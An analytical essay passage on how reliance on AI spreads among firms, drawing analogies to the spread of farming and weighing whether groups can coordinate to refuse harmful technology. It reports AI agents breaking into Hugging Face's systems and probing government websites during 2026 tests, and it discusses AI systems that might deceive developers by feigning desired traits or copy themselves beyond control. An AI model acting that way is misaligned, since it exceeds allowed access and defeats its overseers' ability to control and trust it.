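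Surveys of workers show a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 40.5 per cent of employed Americans used generative AI for work in August 2026, but people spent only 5.3 per cent of all working hours using it. Even so, personal computers took about three times as long to reach a similar level of use at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". People in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do.

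Estimates of how many US firms use AI depend heavily on how firms are weighted. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks employers whether they have used AI in the previous fortnight. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied. These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32 per cent when larger employers counted for more. The latest figure, for the fortnight to 1 November, is 25.0 per cent. It isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because an executive order had by then led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"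 in the question, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

Other surveys find more use, but most of it is limited. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms in their four countries used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs programme. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener than most to try new tools.

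Spending is even more uneven. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median firm among customers of Ramp, an American corporate card company, spends $16.32 a month per employee on AI, less than a $20 ChatGPT subscription. Among the top 1 per cent of firms, the median is $10,200. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) adds that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, which suggests that people still direct most of it. A firm can rely on a tool it uses only on weekdays, as many offices rely on spreadsheets. But together these figures suggest that far fewer firms rely on AI than use it.

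### Growth and copying

In the equation for farmers and foragers, the speed of adoption depends on the growth advantage s plus the copying rate a. Suppose s is 0.45 per cent a year for farming, a is 0.05 per cent, and nobody gives the practice up. Farming then takes about 880 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population, and growth accounts for 90 per cent of the speed of adoption. For AI among firms, suppose s is 5 per cent and a is 50 per cent. Adoption then takes about 8 years, and growth accounts for only 9 per cent of its speed.

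These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes a lot if they change:

| | s, per year | a, per year | Years from 10 to 90 per cent | Share of the work done by growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 0.45% | 0.05% | 879 | 90% |
| AI among firms | 5% | 50% | 8 | 9% |
| AI helps firms less | 0.7% | 50% | 9 | 1% |
| AI helps firms much more | 50% | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| AI is harder to copy | 5% | 5% | 44 | 50% |
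| AI is almost impossible to copy | 5% | 0.5% | 80 | 91% |

The assumed total of 55 per cent a year is close to what the Census figures imply. A rise from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in just under eleven months fits a total of about 50 per cent a year. Answers to an earlier version of the question, which asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, also fit about 50 per cent a year. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 per cent at the beginning of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to EIG, a research organisation.

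The Census figures don't separate s from a, but growth can't have contributed much. If no more firms had taken up AI, a growth advantage of 5 per cent a year would have raised the share from 17.3 per cent to only 17.9. Even that estimate is too high, because the survey counts firms, so a firm that doubles its sales still counts once. Growth affects the count only when firms that use AI fail less often or when new firms start out using it.

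The growth advantage could be much larger than 5 per cent. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), 68 per cent of small firms that used AI frequently reported higher revenue in 2025, compared with 37 per cent of those that rarely or never used it. The survey can't establish that AI caused the difference, since a growing firm has more money to spend on new tools.

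The copying rate is a bigger uncertainty. A rate of 50 per cent is realistic for buying a subscription, but a reorganisation around AI is much harder to copy. If the copying rate for reliance on AI is only 5 per cent, growth accounts for half of the change, which takes 44 years. Competition between firms would then matter much more than the figures on AI use suggest.

### Do better firms expand, or do firms change?

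Economists split an industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and shifts of business towards more productive firms, much as the Price equation splits the spread of farming into changes within villages and differences between them.

For example, two firms each have half of a market, and their workers produce 100 and 60 units a day. The average is 80. Five years later both firms are 10 per cent more productive, and the better one has 55 per cent of the market. The average is now 90.2. About 8 units of the increase come from the firms' own improvement, and about 2 from the better firm's larger share.

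In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues studied manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that improvement inside firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts between firms. They concluded that selection was weak in all four countries, though it affected small and medium-sized firms more. Selection through failure may also be weak. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found that more productive new firms were more likely to survive, but that differences in performance explained only a modest part of which firms closed.

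The balance between improvement inside firms and selection among them varies between economies. *Growth, development, and structural change at the firm-level* (2020) summarises research in which improvement inside firms was especially important in successful developing economies such as China, while selection and the replacement of old firms by new ones played some part in rich countries. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, firms opened and closed without productivity improving. Shifts of business between firms can even slow productivity growth, and in *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) they reduced the measured rate by close to 1 percentage point a year.

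Most of this evidence supports the view that industries change mainly because existing firms change. Competition can still affect what firms do without removing many of them. For example, a firm may improve because its managers are afraid of going bankrupt, and that improvement would count as change inside the firm.

### Adopting before the results are in

When a practice spreads because groups that use it grow faster, its spread is evidence that it helps them grow. European foragers rarely took up farming, so farming could hardly have spread as it did unless farmers multiplied faster or took land from others. The spread of AI is much weaker evidence that AI helps firms.

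Suppose AI slows a firm's growth by 5 percentage points a year, but firms copy it at a rate of 50 per cent a year. The slower growth is too small a disadvantage to stop AI spreading, and it still goes from 10 to 90 per cent of firms in just under ten years. If a tenth of the firms using AI gave it up each year, its share would settle at 78 per cent.

Firms could make this mistake for years because results are hard to interpret. Suppose AI adds 5 percentage points to a firm's annual growth, but growth also varies between firms for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After one year, a manager who compares ten firms that use AI with ten that don't would have about a 29 per cent chance of finding that the users had done worse. If AI instead reduced growth by 5 points, she would have the same chance of finding that it helped. After eight years, the chance of reaching the wrong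 conclusion falls to about 6 per cent, but by then nearly every firm has decided whether to adopt AI.

Firms do seem to be adopting AI before they know its effects. Most of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were using it before their executives had seen any effect from it. TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' expectations of AI with what happened. By late 2025 firms predicted their use of AI well. Just over 20 per cent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 per cent did. But the reasons early adopters gave for using it didn't consistently match later results in their industries. Industry averages can't show that any particular firm was wrong, but they give little support to the idea that early adopters knew what AI would do for them.

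In these conditions, the technologies that spread are the ones leaders believe will win. That weakens the argument that AI must be useful because so many firms have adopted it. Competition can also drive adoption before anyone has lost, as in Dafoe's "vicarious selection" among states. If nobody uses a technology, the equation predicts that nobody ever will, because there are no adopters to grow or be copied, but fear can start adoption. If 5 per cent of the firms without AI adopt it each year because they expect their rivals to, a tenth of firms will have it after about two years, even if no firm has yet lost a customer to a rival that uses it.

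Fear probably isn't the main reason for most current use. At $16 per employee a month, a firm can try AI without a strong belief about who will win, and staff may find it convenient. Fear is more likely to matter for expensive commitments, such as rebuilding a company around AI, because a firm that waits for good evidence might act later than its competitors.

Imitation may also let harmful practices survive. Markov and Markov simulated tribes on a computer in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* and found that competition between groups removed "parasitic" practices from the culture, while selection between individuals hardly did. If copying spreads a practice to every group first, the groups no longer differ in it, and competition between them can do little to remove it. This is only partly a loss for the people in the groups, because competition removes practices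 that hold a group back but keeps those that help the group at its members' expense.

Leaders who copy can also think about what they are copying. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that cultural change becomes less Darwinian the more it depends on people's intelligence. He adds that intelligent copying can still build up good practices, because when many people have taken one useful step, more people are in a position to discover the next. Thousands of firms trying AI at once may therefore find good uses for it sooner than a few cautious ones would. Whether those uses are good for workers depends on what the firms are looking for.

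### Can one practice still take over?

In genetics, a selective sweep occurs when a favourable variant spreads until almost every member of a population carries it. Assadi argues that rapid technical change prevents such sweeps among institutions and practices, because what gives an advantage at one level of technology may not do so at the next. He illustrates this with the saying that generals always fight the last war, which would not be a criticism if wars stayed the same.

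With a growth advantage of 5 per cent a year and no copying, a practice needs about 88 years to go from a 10 per cent share to 90 per cent. If the advantage lasts only ten years, the practice reaches only 15.5 per cent. This helps explain why countries can keep policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He thinks choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does.

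But imitation can also produce sweeps. At a combined rate of 55 per cent a year, a practice takes over in eight years, which may be soon enough even if technology keeps changing. A particular AI model, or a particular way of organising work around it, may be out of date long before every firm has it. Rapid change gives less protection against the spread of reliance on AI, because a firm that replaces one system with a better one still relies on AI and probably finds it harder to go back each time.

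Assadi also cautions that the protection may not last. If technical change slows or stops, the same practices could stay advantageous for centuries, giving even those with a small growth advantage time to spread. Without copying, a practice with an advantage of 0.7 per cent a year, roughly what executives' forecasts imply for AI over the next three years, would need about 630 years to spread. Practices that leaders had adopted by mistake would then tend to disappear, while those that made groups grow would remain, whatever their effect on members' welfare. The present, in which people mostly choose or imitate practices, may therefore be a poor guide to the long run.

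### Harm within one lifetime

When a technology spreads faster, people have less time to notice its harms before it is widely adopted. Suppose a tenth of the population has it at the start, and its bad effects take five years to become clear. By then, 10.2 per cent would have it at the illustrative rate for farming, and about 63 per cent at the rate for AI. Many of those adopters might already have dismissed staff or forgotten how they used to work, so giving it up would be much harder than never adopting it.

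The harm would also fall on people who remember what life was like before. Someone whose grandparents were already farmers couldn't compare her health with that of the foragers who came before them. An office worker whose job gets worse over eight years can compare it with what it used to be, and can complain to her employer, join a union or vote. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, 18 per cent of whom thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. Workers and managers may both be wrong about the future, but workers can raise their concerns before any jobs are lost. So far, worry hasn't kept people from using AI. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of workers use it, though only 15 per cent do so daily.

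Faster adoption makes harm visible, but it can also make the harm worse. An occupation can shrink by half over a forty-year career through retirement alone if employers hire fewer young people. If it shrinks by half in eight years, only about 20% of its workers retire in that time, and another 30% have to leave.

The effect of speed depends on the kind of harm. A mass layoff has identifiable victims who can object within days, so speed may help people connect the harm to its cause. Slower or less visible harms are easier to miss. PYMNTS found that small firms responding to AI were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off, and a graduate who never gets an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason.

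## Can groups that foresee the harm choose not to adopt?

To refuse a harmful technology, a group has to see the harm early enough and survive among neighbours who adopt it. For many foragers, surviving beside farmers was probably harder than foreseeing the harm, though people who call farming a blunder usually assume that early farmers failed to see it.

### Did early farmers choose farming?

Much of the harm was too slow to notice. Marciniak and colleagues found that Neolithic Europeans were nearly 4 cm shorter than their genes predicted. If that gap opened over 500 years, or twenty generations, each generation was only about 2 mm shorter than its parents. The benefits came sooner. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an internet forum post, argues that farming first brought more food and did its damage later. The post is weak evidence by itself, since part of its case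 comes from a list that ChatGPT wrote, but the Malthusian model predicts the same sequence.

By the time villagers noticed the harm, they might have been unable to go back to foraging. If farming feeds twenty times as many people as foraging on the same land, and the village has grown to as many people as its farms can feed, only one villager in twenty could live there by foraging. The others would have to find unoccupied land or starve.

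Assadi concludes that nobody chose farming, so it wasn't "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", as the geographer Jared Diamond once called it. Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so they could never have chosen between a world of farmers and a world of foragers.

They did make smaller choices, though, and some researchers think those choices were sensible. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues in *Optimizing Engines* (2015) that rational choice theory is especially useful where people seem to act against their own interests, and he treats the Neolithic transition as such a case. Researchers who use this method start by supposing that people took the best option open to them. If the choice still looks foolish, they look for a drawback or an alternative they have missed. A family that plants a few seeds after a bad year for game may be choosing well, and so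 may its grandchildren, who plant a little more because there are more of them to feed. Sterelny also doubts that cultural group selection mattered much in human history. Birch and Buskell examine this position in *How we got stuck*, their review of his later work.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They think many people knew about farming for thousands of years and deliberately kept it small, growing some crops in some seasons without depending on them. Some gave it up. In Britain, people who had grown cereals largely stopped around 5,300 years ago and went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs.

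The British case is good evidence that people could abandon crops, but it doesn't show that a crowded farming region could have done so. Britain's population seems to have fallen at about the same time, which would have left more wild food for each person. Graeber and Wengrow are more convincing about the long early period, when farming was a sideline, than about the later one, when most people in farming regions had no other way to feed themselves.

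European foragers are the best test of foresight because they could observe neighboring farmers instead of having to predict what farming would do. Few of them took up farming. Even if they declined because they disliked what they saw, that did not stop farmers from spreading across most of the continent.

### Three ways to keep a choice

Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent a repeat. A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but leads to a world people don't want. Strong multilateral coordination would let separate states agree to avoid the practice and keep to the agreement. A strong defensive advantage would let a group refuse alone, because its rivals couldn't use their greater wealth or numbers against it.

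No government has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi thinks one could grow out of existing international bodies, or could come from conquest if one country's economy pulled far ahead. He notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15, and suggests that a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 per cent to, say, 95. That estimate is too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same gain would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76. Its rivals might also have nuclear weapons, which can protect a much poorer country from conquest.

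A world government could be worse than the competition it replaced. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could last a very long time, since its rulers would have no other states to fall behind. A world government would also have to last, because competition would start again if it broke up after a few centuries.

Coordination has a better record on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, risked overfishing their waters. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. No outside authority had to enforce this, presumably because a fisher who found someone else in his spot knew at once who had cheated. States have managed something similar with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

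Agreements about military power are harder, because they can change the balance of power. Suppose two countries both think the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could save many lives by giving it 60 per cent of the land instead of fighting. But the extra land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest later. Assadi discusses a proposal, first made for climate treaties, that each country should hand over a large deposit and lose it if it cheats. If a country could gain $10 billion by cheating and inspectors would catch it half the time, the deposit would need to be more than $20 billion to deter it.

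Inspectors also have to detect cheating, and software makes that difficult. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about an imaginary disarmament treaty. Contestants wrote code for a device that checks whether an object is a real nuclear warhead. The code had to look honest to experts while secretly helping one side cheat. With the winning program, an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. Under a treaty limiting how armies use AI, inspectors would have to check much larger programs and know that the army ran the same ones after the inspection.

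Meeting all three conditions would only make a choice possible. People would still need to know what they were choosing, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone can know enough about the distant future. Rapid change makes this harder. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's inventions arriving ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. They compare this to living through the same century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because people wouldn't think any faster. They expect AI to cause an acceleration of about this size. That is far from certain, but even a much smaller one would leave less time for trial and error. They recommend setting up rules and institutions in advance, while there is still time to debate them.

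### How likely is a future nobody chose?

Assadi turns his three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are missing, its probability must be at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose each condition has a 30 per cent chance of arising if the earlier ones fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Assadi wants to show that someone who dismisses the danger must be very confident about at least one of the conditions, or fairly confident about several. He doesn't argue for these or any other figures.

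The table shows how much the result depends on the inputs. The last column gives the result if an evolutionary future is 50% likely, rather than certain, without the three conditions.

| Chance of each condition, if the earlier ones fail | Lower bound if an evolutionary future is then certain | Lower bound if it then happens half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 36% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 13% | 6% |
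| 70% | 3% | 1% |

The later probabilities are conditional. States in a world that has failed to form a government may distrust each other, which would make coordination less likely there than in general. If the three chances were 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the bound would rise to about 50 per cent.

The claim that an evolutionary future is certain without the three conditions depends partly on what "strong" coordination means. If it means enough coordination to stop unwanted changes, the claim is close to true by definition, but it is then very hard to say how likely such coordination is. If it means something we could recognise in advance, such as treaties with inspectors and penalties, the claim could easily be false, because weaker arrangements might be enough when a practice gives only a small advantage.

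Competition might also lead to a future people like, which wouldn't count as an evolutionary future. States competed hard over the past two centuries, and plenty of people in 1800 would have chosen the longer and richer lives that followed. Assadi accepts that what is good and what wins may be related, but sees no reason to expect them to match perfectly. That seems right, and it is a reason to put the probability of an evolutionary future below certainty, though it doesn't determine how far below.

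The bound also doesn't specify when groups will adopt. Assadi is concerned with the very long run, in which even a weak pressure has time to take effect. California's foragers went on foraging for thousands of years without a world government or a treaty with the farmers of the Southwest. The 34 per cent therefore can't be used to predict whether firms and states will come to rely on AI by 2040.

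Other considerations raise the probability. Assadi says that a world government would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but wouldn't guarantee it, since the government might not use its power or might use it badly. If the conditions, when present, still failed to prevent such a future one time in five, the probability would rise from 34 to 47 per cent. The calculation is useful for finding out what someone is assuming, but its result is no more reliable than the three guesses about the distant future that go into it.

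### Can people breed AI to be harmless?

People decide which AI systems get built, which is another reason for hope. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will nonetheless favour selfish AI systems, because developers who insist on safer ones will lose out. Like Assadi, he allows that global coordination could stop this, but he says the degree needed would be unprecedented.

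Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems are more like farm animals and dogs than wild species. They call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders who wanted gentle dogs killed those that bit people, or stopped them from breeding, and over time dogs became gentle. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release and which to drop. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by outcompeting other models in the wild. As long as people do the selecting, AI systems should develop the traits people select for.

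Those traits can be unpleasant. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" by copying themselves without human control.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. They think AI development may be moving towards the second. In his reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their main objection. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits like fur and milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, but developers select AI for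 intelligence, and people can control animals because they are more intelligent.

Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming any harder to control. This isn't a very good answer, because Boudry and Friederich say in their own paper that a chess program has no idea what it is, how people trained it, or how it affects the world, and they expect developers to build systems that do know these things. Such a system could work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. They respond that a system would have a motive to pretend only if it were already somewhat selfish, so selection wouldn't have made it selfish. That may be true, but the breeders would still have a selfish system that was deceiving them.

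Boudry's argument about the number of breeders is stronger. Müller and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes an AI system, anyone can copy and modify it, so no single company controls what happens next. Boudry notes that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan and produced many different breeds rather than one ferocious kind.

Even if Boudry and Friederich are right about AI systems, they haven't shown that people can refuse to rely on them. People domesticated wheat by choosing which seeds to plant, and over many generations they got wheat that kept its grain on the stalk until harvest. Wheat had the traits its breeders wanted, but many early farmers still lived worse than foragers. They couldn't control how many neighbours would grow wheat, how many children those neighbours would raise, or what would happen to land that people used only for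 hunting.

Helpful, obedient AI could spread in the same way. A firm might use it to replace workers who wanted to keep their jobs, and the AI would be doing what its owner asked. The people who choose an AI system's traits often don't have to live with the results. Boudry mentions cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive because addiction was profitable. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition between companies can produce an outcome that no company intended.

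### Groups that refused

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, is the most famous case of a country turning away from a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin told how Japan then chose to go back to the sword. Dafoe gives a similar account, in which the shoguns paid gunmakers not to make guns.

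Historians of Japan have disputed this story. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes guns as common in the countryside, where farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. On this view the Japanese never gave up the gun, but they stopped fighting wars with it and so had little reason to improve it.

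The shoguns had ended the wars among more than 200 regional lords, so the lords no longer needed better guns than their neighbours. Within Japan, the shogun did roughly what Assadi hopes a world government could do. The sea protected the country from outsiders until Perry's steamships arrived.

The Amish, a Christian group who live mostly in the United States, have refused more technologies, and for longer. Each local church decides what its members may use, mainly by considering how it would affect family and community life. Churches often watch what happens when a few members try something before making a rule about it. Many forbid owning a car but allow members to ride in one, or keep the telephone out of the house but allow one in a shed that several families share. These rules are similar to the distinction between using AI and relying on it, since a family that walks to a shed to make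 a call can use a telephone without organising its life around it.

A group that holds back from technology can still outgrow others if its customs also lead to large families. The Amish number more than 400,000, about 0.12 per cent of Americans. Their population grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, doubling roughly every twenty years, because they have large families and most of their children stay. If the rest of the country grew by 0.5 per cent a year and nothing else changed, the Amish would make up a tenth of Americans in about 150 years.

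But the Amish don't have to defend themselves. They are pacifists in a country with the world's most expensive armed forces, and courts protect their farms from seizure. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish can also buy steel, medicine and diesel engines from people who live differently. A country made up entirely of Amish would have to get these goods some other way, and it would need someone else to defend it.

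Assadi's example of a shielded group is the Andamanese, foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean. For most of history, farmers had no ships that could reach the most isolated islands, so the people there didn't have to choose foraging over farming or defend that choice. On one island, North Sentinel, people still live by foraging and drive visitors away with arrows. Arrows wouldn't stop a modern navy, so the islanders' way of life now depends on the restraint of India, which governs the island and forbids outsiders to approach it.

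These cases offer only limited encouragement, because groups that refused without protection have mostly disappeared and left few records of what they decided. Some of Europe's last foragers may have been as determined as the Amish. A firm that refuses AI would need similar protection, such as customers who will pay more for human work. A small state might rely on allies, as Costa Rica does, but the United States and China have no such protector.

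### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work several times in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

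These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence of foresight, because each company was reacting to something that had already gone wrong. They also cost much less than a pause of a year or two would.

In February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is Assadi's third condition applied to a company. A firm can pause and still be ahead when it resumes only if it was far ahead to begin with.

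Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for collective restraint in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two months after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whatever others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Neither company promised to slow down alone, as one would expect if both would prefer a slower race but neither wants to lose it.

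Governments did little to solve that problem. Later in September the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. Talking may help each side learn what the other is doing, but it doesn't commit either to giving anything up. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

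Most of this concerns how fast companies build AI rather than how much people rely on it. If every company stopped training new models tomorrow, employers could still spend the next decade reorganising around existing ones, just as people could have kept farming with old kinds of wheat under a ban on new ones.

Rules about use are older and less dramatic. Since 2018 European data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone, with exceptions for consent, some contracts and cases where another law allows it. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned most systems that try to read workers' emotions. These laws apply to every employer in the territory, so an employer who obeys them doesn't lose business to a local rival who is free to ignore them. States have no government above them that can bind them all in this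 way.

Such a rule survives competition better when it costs less. Suppose a state forbids employers to let AI alone decide whom to fire. A firm with 1,000 workers that dismisses 50 people a year might need a manager to spend three hours on each case, at $60 an hour. The rule would cost it $9,000 a year, and hardly any firm would move abroad to save that. It would protect people from some careless decisions, though a busy manager may approve whatever the AI recommends.

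A rule that kept people in their jobs would be far more expensive. In the example of seven competing firms, a firm that automated 35 per cent of its tasks instead of 65 per cent gave up $4.50 a day for each original job. For 1,000 jobs and 250 working days, that is more than $1.1 million a year. If the seven firms were the only competitors, a government could impose that cost on all of them equally, and their owners would be better off. But if an eighth firm could sell the same goods from a country without the rule, the seven would lose customers to it. Their government would then have to keep out the imports, reach an agreement with the other country, or drop the rule.
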